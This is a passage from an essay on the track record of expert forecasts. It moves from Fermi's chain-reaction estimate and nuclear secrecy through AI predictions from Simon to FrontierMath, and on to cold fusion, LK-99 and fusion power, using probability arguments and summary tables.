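Szilard asked Rabi, who was also at Columbia, to tell Fermi that the work should stay secret because it might lead to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. In Szilard's account, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of ...".

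In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Yudkowsky writes that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. This matches Fermi's estimate of a 10 percent chance that it was possible, but the wording makes a rough number given under questioning sound like a firm conclusion. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but admits that he did not keep the source.

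*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a later retelling from If Anyone Builds It, keeps the ten percent figure but has Rabi ask Fermi whether chain reactions were "the real deal". It omits the request for secrecy, which may have been part of what Fermi thought was nuts. All these versions depend on Szilard's memory, about twenty years later, of a conversation in which he had disagreed with Fermi.

An event that someone called 10 percent likely should happen one time in ten, so its happening once says little about his judgement. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that Fermi was a poor judge, whose "ten percents" came true 30 percent of the time. After the chain reaction works, that suspicion should rise to

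(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25 percent.

Fermi gave a ten percent chance to something that then happened. That one outcome can multiply the odds that he was a poor judge by at most ten, even if a poor judge's ten percent predictions always came true. If he had said one in a thousand, it could have multiplied them by as much as a thousand. To find out whether his estimates were sound, we would need many more of them, including estimates for things that never happened.

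Fermi's estimate of 10 percent may still have been too low. Szilard looked at the same surplus of neutrons and thought their release very likely. But Fermi was estimating the chance both that neutrons would be released and that enough of them would survive to keep the reaction going. If he put the first at 50 percent and the second at 20 percent, he would have arrived at 10 percent.

He also changed his mind quickly. Experiments at Columbia showed in March that fission releases neutrons, and that same month he told the US Navy that a controlled reaction or an explosion might be possible, according to *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the American government's 1945 report on the bomb. A few months later he, Szilard and Anderson made the opposite mistake and were inclined to conclude that uranium and ordinary water would sustain a reaction, until the physicist George Placzek pointed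 out that the water would absorb too many neutrons. The same chapter states that nobody could decide, as late as the summer of 1940, whether a chain reaction was obtainable.

Fermi's reaction to his ten percent estimate is easier to criticise than the estimate itself. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility that the reaction would work, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would and taking precautions. Rabi did not dispute the estimate, but his remark about dying supports Szilard's approach.

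### Aird's doubts and the replies

Michael Aird examined both stories in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), his reply to Ord and Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Rutherford's speech had helped to provoke Szilard's idea the next day, so the timing was not a coincidence. In Aird's view, this made the forecast's failure less surprising than Ord had suggested.

One commenter thought this supported Ord and Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that technology is hard to predict, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal of atomic power to inspire someone to work out how to get it. If experts' dismissals regularly had this effect, the commenter added, their forecasts would be worse than useless, because the breakthroughs they denied most confidently would be the most likely to happen. Aird accepted much of this and agreed that some forecasts defeat themselves, but he thought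 ordinary error and a weak tendency towards accuracy usually matter more.

The commenter was right about the logic, but both of them probably gave the speech too much credit. Hahn and Strassmann did not need Szilard's idea to discover fission. After that discovery, Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris thought of the chain reaction independently. Szilard did much to advance the American work after 1939, so the reactor might have come later without him, but Rutherford's forecast would very likely still have failed.

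Aird suggested that Fermi may have communicated his estimate badly, a problem that asking for a number can fix. A commenter who thought a misleading phrase does as much damage as a bad estimate was less hopeful. If experts have reasons to say "remote" when they privately believe the chance is 10 percent, the public cannot tell from their words whether a technology is close.

The same commenter argued that the exact number was a distraction. Less than four years before running the first reactor, Fermi thought such a reactor probably couldn't work, so he evidently lacked most of the information he needed. That is a good argument for wide uncertainty about new technologies, but the number still matters because an official has reason to prepare for a 10 percent chance and not for a 0.001 percent chance.

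### What secrecy hid

Szilard tried to stop publication in the spring of 1939. He and his friends persuaded Fermi to hold back his results and won promises of help from Britain. But Joliot's group, which doubted that everyone would keep such a pact, refused. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart writes that the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and it led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Anyone who read the journals could still follow the subject.

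In the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which decided what to withhold. The government had no part in this. Some important results had already gone unpublished at Szilard's urging.

| Finding | When | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Splitting uranium releases neutrons | March 1939 | Yes |
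| A reactor will work, given a suitable material to slow the neutrons | June 1939 to February 1940 | No |
| Carbon is a suitable material | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor can make plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb | Spring 1940 | No |
| Enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 can be separated for a bomb | Spring 1940 | No |

In 1939 Bohr, Fermi and the French physicists all thought that an atomic bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart considers them entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Like Newcomb and Bickerton, they had a sound objection to one design. Findings that gave reason to expect a better design emerged the next year. A forecaster needed these findings most, but they were unpublished, and hardly anyone outside the secret projects saw them.

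Secrecy misled specialists as well as the public. German physicists measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, got too high a figure, and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough. Fermi and Anderson had the right figure but had not published it, so the Germans could not check theirs against it.

In an open field, hearing nothing is fairly good evidence that nothing is about to happen. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a breakthrough is near, and that you would see signs of it 90 percent of the time if it were. If you see none, the chance falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2 percent. If secrecy means you would see signs only 10 percent of the time, it falls only to 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18 percent. (Both sums assume no false alarms.)

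When scientists suddenly stop publishing on a subject, it can be a sign that they are working on it in secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Few people were in a position to notice such a stop. Harry Truman learned the details of the American project only after he became president in April 1945, and most of the world learned of it from the news about Hiroshima.

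Yudkowsky uses that general surprise as evidence that people outside a leading project cannot see a breakthrough coming. Aird objected that a secret wartime programme is a poor guide to research that companies and universities conduct more openly, as he thought was the case for AI in 2020. He also noted that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had nuclear programmes, so more people expected the bomb than Yudkowsky implies. Another commenter replied that the openness of AI research in 2020 mattered less than its openness when the largest advances came, and he expected it to be closed by then.

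## Dismissals and promises in the history of AI

In July 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, an early learning machine. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Eleven years later, two leading AI researchers wrote that they expected little from more elaborate versions of the perceptron. No machine yet does everything on the Navy's list, but today's language models descend from the versions the researchers doubted. The first forecast was too optimistic and the second too pessimistic, and the history of AI contains many of both.

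### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, dates the prediction to 1960. Other writers date it to 1965, when it appeared in Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*. The prediction was wrong on either date, and no machine can yet do all the work of a plumber or a nurse.

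Other leading researchers shared Simon's optimism. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. A few years later Marvin Minsky of MIT thought the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. These men knew as much about the subject as anyone alive, and they had seen real results. Simon's program had proved 38 theorems from a standard work on mathematical logic, which few people could have done.

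Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes a later, much more accurate chess forecast. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly concluded that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. They had thirty years of measurements and only two years left to predict, so their task was far easier than Simon and Newell's.

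### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating carefully chosen Russian sentences into English. The US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation then paid for about a decade of research on machine translation. In 1964 the agencies wanted to know what their money was producing, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

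In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", meaning translation good enough to use without a human editor. The committee thought sudden success possible but very unlikely. It quoted Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, though he said no one knew how soon.

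ALPAC had good evidence about the systems of the time. One of them translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets". Another printed both "onion" and "bow" for a word that can mean either. In a test with physics texts, people who read the raw computer output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the output by hand made it more readable but removed the savings. The Air Force paid $36 per 1,000 Russian words for edited machine translation and $33 for human translation by outside contractors.

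The committee also found no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered with the employment service in Washington to find work, and the service had no requests for a full-time translator. So the case against paying for machine translation was partly economic and would have held even if the machines had been somewhat better.

ALPAC still wanted the government to support computer-based study of language as a science. Some of its reviewers feared that officials would use the report to justify cutting funds for that research too, and Pierce wrote a separate statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year. Their fear was reasonable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years and convinced the public and other scientists that the idea was hopeless. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that enthusiasm had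 faded and only a few American projects remained.

Hutchins agrees with the committee that the translations were poor and did not justify their cost. He faults it for considering only the American government's need to read Russian, when businesses and other countries needed translation far more. He also thinks it unfair to compare general-purpose systems with the 1954 demonstration, which only had to handle sentences its designers had picked. ALPAC's figure of $20 million in government spending included computer equipment and other research, so the amount spent on machine translation was probably $12 to $13 million.

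Hutchins thinks that one of the four systems whose output ALPAC printed as a bad example was a forerunner of Systran. The Air Force was using Systran by 1970 and the European Commission by 1976, mostly for rough drafts and for readers who only wanted the gist. ALPAC underestimated how soon bad translations would be useful. But it was right about translation that needs no editor, which remained out of reach for most purposes for at least another forty years.

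The loss of American funding probably explains only part of that delay. Research continued in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins's *Machine Translation* describes a revival with new methods in the 1980s, but nobody produced reliable general translation in those decades. The methods that eventually worked learned from enormous collections of existing translations, which no computer in 1966 could have stored or processed.

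### What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron in the late 1950s as a simplified model of nerve cells. In their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky (1969) and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert write that such machines make decisions "by adding up evidence obtained from many small experiments". Each experiment is a simple test on part of the input, such as whether a given point in a picture is dark. The machine multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the weighted results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights.

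The best-known limitation of these machines is that they cannot tell whether two inputs differ if each test looks at only one input. Let the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ each be 0 or 1, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t*. The machine answers yes when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*.

To be right in all four cases, it needs the following.

| Inputs | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0 ≤ *t* |
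| 1, 0 | Yes | *w*₁ > *t* |
| 0, 1 | Yes | *w*₂ > *t* |
| 1, 1 | No | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than *t*, which contradicts the last row. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find them.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. For example, to decide whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd, at least one of the tests has to cover every point at once, which defeats the purpose of having small tests. They also found tasks that perceptrons do well, such as telling triangles from squares. Papert (1988) says in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of their book consists of findings in favour of perceptrons.

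A second layer removes the difficulty with two inputs. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a third turns on when the first is on and the second is off. Researchers knew this in 1969, but they had no good way to train the earlier layer. Minsky and Papert wrote that it was an important problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their "intuitive judgment that the extension [to networks with many layers] is sterile".

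Minsky and Papert labelled their remark about sterility as a guess and asked others to test it. It was a bad guess, and O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls it the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Many readers did not separate the guess from the theorems. Papert writes that people took the book as proof that neural networks were dead, when he and Minsky had "really demonstrated something much less than this".

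Papert admits to some hostility behind the research, and says that he and Minsky thought money and effort were being wasted on neural networks. American funders gave the networks little support in the 1970s, though a few researchers carried on. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the theorems alone did not settle the matter. In Olazaran's account, researchers at the time could interpret them in several ways, and the harshest interpretation won because a rival approach, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, was gaining control of the field's money and institutions.

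In the mid-1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers. With this method, a small network learned in 2,232 rounds of training to tell whether two inputs differ. Papert wrote in 1988 that people were seriously exaggerating the power of the new networks. He had a point about the networks of that time, since Mitchell also describes them as unable to scale up to complex problems. From about 2010, much larger data sets, faster chips and better training methods overcame that obstacle.

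In the same essay, Papert says it is hard to respect the critics who complained that the Wright brothers' short hop on a beach did not prove that air travel was feasible. He also recalls that he and Minsky, who knew perceptrons extremely well, sometimes needed years to prove an intuition about them or discover that it was badly flawed. They had not tested their intuitive judgment about many layers in this way.

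### Lighthill and the explosion of possibilities

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who studied fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion of AI. In his 1973 report, he approved of automating particular industrial tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He objected to work on general-purpose robots and programs, which was supposed to connect the two areas, and said it had achieved very little of what its supporters had promised.

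Lighthill's main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program chooses among 30 possible moves at every turn. To look four turns ahead, it must consider 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences of moves, and to look eight turns ahead, about 656 billion. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore fail completely on a slightly larger one, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only about two turns further ahead. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people gave them a great deal of knowledge about the particular problem.

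Mitchell writes that funding for AI fell sharply in Britain after this report, and in the United States after a similarly negative study for the Defense Department. British AI research then continued at only a few universities until the government began a large computing programme in 1983.

Lighthill's argument was correct, and it described the programs of the 1970s well. The commercial successes of the early 1980s were "expert systems", which worked from rules that human specialists had written for one narrow subject. According to Mitchell, they broke down in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common sense that they did not know how to write down. But Lighthill's argument, like Newcomb's law of size, applied to a particular design, in this case programs that search blindly through the possibilities. It did not rule out a program that learns from examples which possibilities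 to ignore.

### A hundred years for Go

In July 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, *The New York Times* ran an article about Go, a board game that was much harder for computers. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, so there are roughly 3.9 billion ways to play the next four moves instead of 1.5 million. It is also difficult to write a formula for working out who is winning. The article quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed the game, as saying that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go.

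Less than nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, four games to one. It had learned from millions of positions in human games and then from playing against itself, and it used neural networks to choose promising moves and judge positions.

Hut also said that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat any existing program within a few months, which was fair in 1997. He was an expert on simulating the motions of stars by computer, not on AI or Go programs, so his forecast is weak evidence about experts in those fields. A better example is Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the following years. In 2014 he guessed that a computer would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start, though he added that he did not like making predictions.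 AlphaGo did it two years later. It used his search method, but he could not have known how much neural networks would add.

No funder seems to have given up on computer Go because of such forecasts. The field was a small academic specialty until Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and could pay for far more computing.

### Linguists on language models

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn what the text means. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. They argued that if one of the islanders asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected words like "bear" and "stick" with anything in the world. They tested GPT-2, a language model of the time, on the question and got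 nonsense.

Bender and Koller were right about GPT-2, but later models that learned almost entirely from text gave sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the octopus in their thought experiment had seen only the messages of two people, while these models had processed a large part of the internet. They could also say that giving good advice is not the same as understanding it. If understanding requires a connection to things outside language, no amount of useful advice could refute them. Their philosophical claim may still be true, but it misled people who took it as a forecast of what the systems would be able to do.

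In 2021 Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without knowing what the words mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, gives the usual reply that this underestimates what pattern-matching can achieve at a large enough scale.

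In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in *The New York Times* that ChatGPT might well misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" as saying that John won't talk to anyone. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and reported that it usually got the meaning right. Chomsky and his co-authors should have run this easy test before publishing.

Many specialists who had no theoretical objection were also surprised. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a week before a leading conference on language processing, and Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled attendees asking one another whether it would be the last such conference. Secrecy had kept forecasters from seeing the decisive results in the nuclear case, but anyone in the field could have seen those that preceded ChatGPT, because its model was a refinement of GPT-3, which had been public for more than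 two years.

Unlike ALPAC and Lighthill, these critics did not dry up the money. Companies paid for most of the work, and they kept spending more.

### Tao and the problems that were supposed to last

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred new mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best AI systems solved fewer than 2 percent of them. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, looked at some of the hardest problems and thought they would "resist AIs for several years at least". He thought that in the near term someone who was not an expert in the area might solve them with help from AI and algebra software.

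The next month OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems. They varied considerably in difficulty, and OpenAI had paid for the collection and could see most of it, so this was not yet a clear refutation. In July 2025 Epoch added an even harder set, Tier 4, on which the best system scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, and that Epoch had declared the set saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguished the best systems from one another.

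The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4 instead of 50. But the errors cannot explain much of the rise. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent would have meant solving only about 9 percent of the rest.

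Tao was right about the systems of 2024, and his forecast was modest and carefully worded. He could judge how hard a problem was for mathematicians, but he had no special knowledge of how quickly AI would improve. If "several years" means three to five, he was off by a factor of about two, a much smaller error than Hut's or Simon's.

### Why the promises keep coming

Forecasts about self-driving cars show that optimism about AI continued long after the 1960s. Mitchell collects several. In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted in a headline that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020. The next year *Business Insider* expected 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. None of these predictions came true. In October 2020 Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part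 of Phoenix, Arizona. By the spring of 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week in a handful of American cities, but its fleet was still far short of a million cars. The forecasters were right that the technology would exist by 2020 but badly wrong about how soon it would work everywhere.

Mitchell describes a cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to confident predictions and generous funding, followed by a period of disappointment and cuts that people in the field call an AI winter. The AI researcher Drew McDermott warned in 1984 that funding might collapse within five years if, among other things, autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". A winter set in at about that time. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her not to mention artificial intelligence in job applications.

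She blames four mistaken assumptions for the recurring optimism. One is that any advance on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Another is that what people find easy must be easy for machines. People see, walk and talk without noticing how much their brains are doing, so they underestimate how hard it is to build machines that can do the same. This assumption probably misled Simon, whose program could prove theorems. It also fits the difficulty of building self-driving cars, which have to cope with pedestrians and odd junctions that drivers barely think about.

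The third mistake is taking the names of programs and tests too literally. McDermott suggested that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he can convince anyone that it understands something. Similarly, a program that outscores people on a test called "reading comprehension" may be using a statistical shortcut to the answers. The last mistake, in Mitchell's view, is assuming that intelligence is all in the brain and could exist without a body.

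These assumptions explain past failures better than they predict future ones. Mitchell listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest things for machines, and conversational companions among the technologies that had disappointed their supporters. Less than two years later, ChatGPT could talk fluently about almost anything. Tasks that people find easy are often hard for machines, but a forecaster can't tell from that alone which of them will stay hard, or for how long.

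### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to find out what forecasters usually say about AI, which individual stories can't show. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), used 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, which the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had collected from books, articles and websites. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single year, which took some judgement because many forecasters had given a range or been vague about what they meant.

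The predicted dates were spread over many decades, but more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The same cluster appeared in predictions by experts, predictions by non-experts, and predictions that had already failed. A date twenty years away is close enough to excite people, but nobody will hold the forecaster to it soon.

Armstrong and Sotala also found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. If that were true, older forecasters would tend to give nearer dates. Armstrong and Sotala tested this by comparing the predicted dates with each forecaster's life expectancy.

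Forecasters could consistently predict human-level AI in "twenty years" in both 1960 and 2010, because if the chance of arrival is one in twenty every year, the average wait is always twenty years. But at that rate, the chance of no human-level AI in the 52 years from 1960 to 2012 would be 0.95⁵², or about 7 percent. Its absence is therefore fairly good evidence that the early forecasters were too optimistic and not just unlucky.

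The 95 predictions are not a fair sample of expert opinion, because people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who don't. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking everyone in a chosen group. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Armstrong's work in concluding that most attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective. They suggest that the target may be the reason, because progress towards human-level AI has no agreed measure comparable to a chess rating.

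### Which way do the errors run?

The forecasts in this history that gave some idea of a date can be lined up against what happened.

| Forecast | Year made | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, chess champion | 1957 | 10 years | 40 years |
| Simon, any human work | 1960 or 1965 | 20 years | More than 60 years so far |
| Russell and Norvig, chess | 1995 | 2 years | 2 years |
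| Hut, Go | 1997 | 100 years or more | 19 years |
| Coulom, Go | 2014 | About 10 years | 2 years |
| *The Guardian*, self-driving cars for everyone | 2015 | 5 years | More than 11 years so far |
| Tao, hard FrontierMath problems | 2024 | Several years at least | Less than 2 years |

Experts on AI have made large errors in both directions, so the record does not support a general rule that they are too pessimistic or too optimistic. ALPAC and Lighthill, who gave no dates, were right for decades about the kind of system they had examined.

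The errors seem to depend on the task. Computers succeeded sooner than sceptics expected at Go and mathematics problems, where they can check their answers and easily practise millions of times. The promises that failed were about doing all human work or driving on any road, where there is no complete list of what can go wrong and practice is slow or dangerous. Language models do not fit this pattern neatly, because conversation has no score. With so few cases, some other pattern could easily fit equally well.

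The table also makes sceptics look worse than they were, because a forecast that something will take a long time can be proved wrong at any point but proved right only once that time has passed. Hut's hundred years could not be confirmed before 2097. Anyone who said in 1965 that machines would need at least sixty years to do all human work could not be proved right until recently, and hardly anyone remembers who said it. Yngve expected fully automatic translation some day and declined to guess when. He turned out to be right, but his answer was of little help to a committee that had to recommend a budget.

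## What a list of famous mistakes can prove

People still quote Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Hut's hundred-year estimate for Go because nuclear power arrived and a computer won. A list of such remarks suffers from selection bias, since its cases were picked for how they turned out. Sorting cases by whether experts accepted the idea and whether it worked makes it easy to see which kinds of cases the list leaves out.

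| | It worked | It failed, or came very late |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts rejected it** | Powered flight, nuclear energy, travel to the Moon | Perpetual motion, cold fusion, the LK-99 superconductor |
| **Experts accepted it** | The Manhattan Project, Apollo | Fusion power by 1975, electricity too cheap to meter |

Nearly all the famous stories come from the top left cell. Nuclear energy and the Moon appear twice because different people judged them at different dates. The essay *Technology Forecasting* uses the Manhattan Project and Apollo to show how planners can succeed against long odds. Every route looked very difficult, so they funded several at once and needed only one to work. Such successes rarely appear in books about prediction, because stories about experts who predicted correctly are dull.

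### Rejected, and it did not work

A perpetual-motion machine would do useful work forever without fuel. In one of the oldest designs, weights on hinged arms swing outward on one side of a wheel, where they pull harder. But there are always fewer weights on that side, so the pulls balance and the wheel stops. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine such machines, but inventors kept building them. In 1986 the US National Bureau of Standards tested a motor whose inventor, Joseph Newman, had sued the Patent Office for refusing him a patent. The motor put out less power than it took in under every condition tested.

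Cold fusion took more work to reject. In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, chemists at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. Fusion normally requires temperatures of millions of degrees. Pons and Fleischmann had passed a current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, using palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen, for one of the electrodes. They measured more heat than they could explain chemically, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

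The US Energy Department asked its advisers to investigate cold fusion, and a panel spent six months visiting laboratories and collecting results. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989) lists five groups that reported excess heat in published or submitted papers and thirteen that reported finding none. Other laboratories usually failed to find the heat when they tested cells or materials from groups that had reported it. During its visits, the panel never saw a running cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

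The missing radiation was even harder to explain. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce helium and a neutron about half the time, and tritium and a proton the other half. One watt of heat requires roughly 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would release more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed in the room. Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billionth of the neutrons their heat implied.

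Palladium holds deuterium nuclei farther apart than ordinary deuterium gas does, although supporters of cold fusion hoped it would bring them closer together. The closest nuclei in the metal are about 0.17 nanometres apart, compared with 0.074 in the gas. Even the gas does not fuse noticeably. The panel calculated that a mass of it equal to the Sun's would produce one fusion a year.

The panel found the evidence for cold fusion unpersuasive but did not claim to have disproved it, because supporters could blame any failed experiment on some unknown condition. It advised against a special research programme but was sympathetic to modest funding for careful experiments. Google later spent $10 million on a new investigation, according to Silicon Republic's *Google gives up on taboo cold fusion dream after spending $10m*. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reported that the investigation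 had found no evidence of the effect, but Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* quotes the researchers as saying that nobody could rule it out entirely without more work.

In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127°C. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, and all confirmed ones need either very low temperatures or very high pressure. The team's evidence included a sharp drop in resistance as the material cooled.

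Laboratories around the world made their own samples, and none found direct evidence of superconductivity. The Institute of Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) traced the drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulfide, whose crystal structure changes at about the temperature where the drop occurs. Its researchers compared samples containing 5 percent and 70 percent copper sulfide. Only the 70 percent sample showed the sudden drop, and ScienceAlert reports that its resistance never reached zero.

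A Korean committee reached the same verdict that December (Kim, 2023, *Academics say no scientific proof for LK-99 as superconductor*). The claimants' institute had provided no samples, so the committee had to rely on published data and other laboratories' replication attempts. It rejected one material and did not say that room-temperature superconductors are impossible. If someone later makes one from a different compound, the committee will still have been right about LK-99, although a careless historian might list its verdict among the famous mistakes.

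These three failures are also unusual because each got a lot of publicity. Most rejected ideas that would have failed leave only a letter in a file, so nobody can accurately count the cases in the top right cell either.

### Accepted, and late or never

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy by predicting that someone would find a method for "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner within the next two decades" (Jacquinot 2009, *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*). The prediction came true in the literal sense, because research machines were producing controlled fusion reactions by 1975. But *Time* reported that he meant useful electricity by that date, and no fusion plant was supplying any as of May 2026.

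Others made similar promises. In the 1950s Amasa Bishop, who directed American fusion research, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", according to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*. A 1968 article, excerpted in Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, predicted fusion power within 30 years. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls that the reactor was supposedly 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 30 years away when they were 30.

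But most fusion scientists may never have believed the early dates. *Time* reported that at the second conference, in 1958, nearly all of them agreed that practical fusion power was many years off. Edward Teller compared the field to flying a hundred years earlier, and doubted that fusion would be economical before the end of the century. He was right, but Bhabha's forecast makes a better story, so a list of broken promises has the same selection bias as a list of wrongful rejections.

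Some fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money. Carlos Romero Talamás, who founded a fusion company, argues in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* that the optimistic dates assumed steady funding, which never came. A forecast that depends on funding is hard to score if the funding doesn't arrive, but Bhabha's prediction, as quoted, included no such condition. Engineering problems also remain. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers put into the fuel. But the facility fires one to three times a day, and a power plant would need about ten shots a second.

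In 1954 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter" at home. Terzic (2018), in *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, says this promise has not yet been fulfilled.

Defenders of nuclear power sometimes say that Strauss was talking about fusion, which was still secret. *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, finds no sign of this in his papers. When reporters asked Strauss a few days later about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, he repeated the claim and said he hoped to live to see it. In August 1955, the month of Bhabha's prediction, he described fusion power as a very long-range prospect.

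Few specialists agreed with Strauss about fission either. In 1951 General Electric's research director, C. G. Suits, had called atomic power expensive and expected it to stay so for a long time. Makhijani (2004), a critic of nuclear power, points out that even with free fuel, supplying a household would have cost about 85 percent as much, because most of the money goes on generating equipment and the network. Strauss said in the speech that the prediction was his own and not the commission's. It belongs in the bottom right cell only if one enthusiastic official's view counts as expert opinion.

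### What does a rejection tell you?

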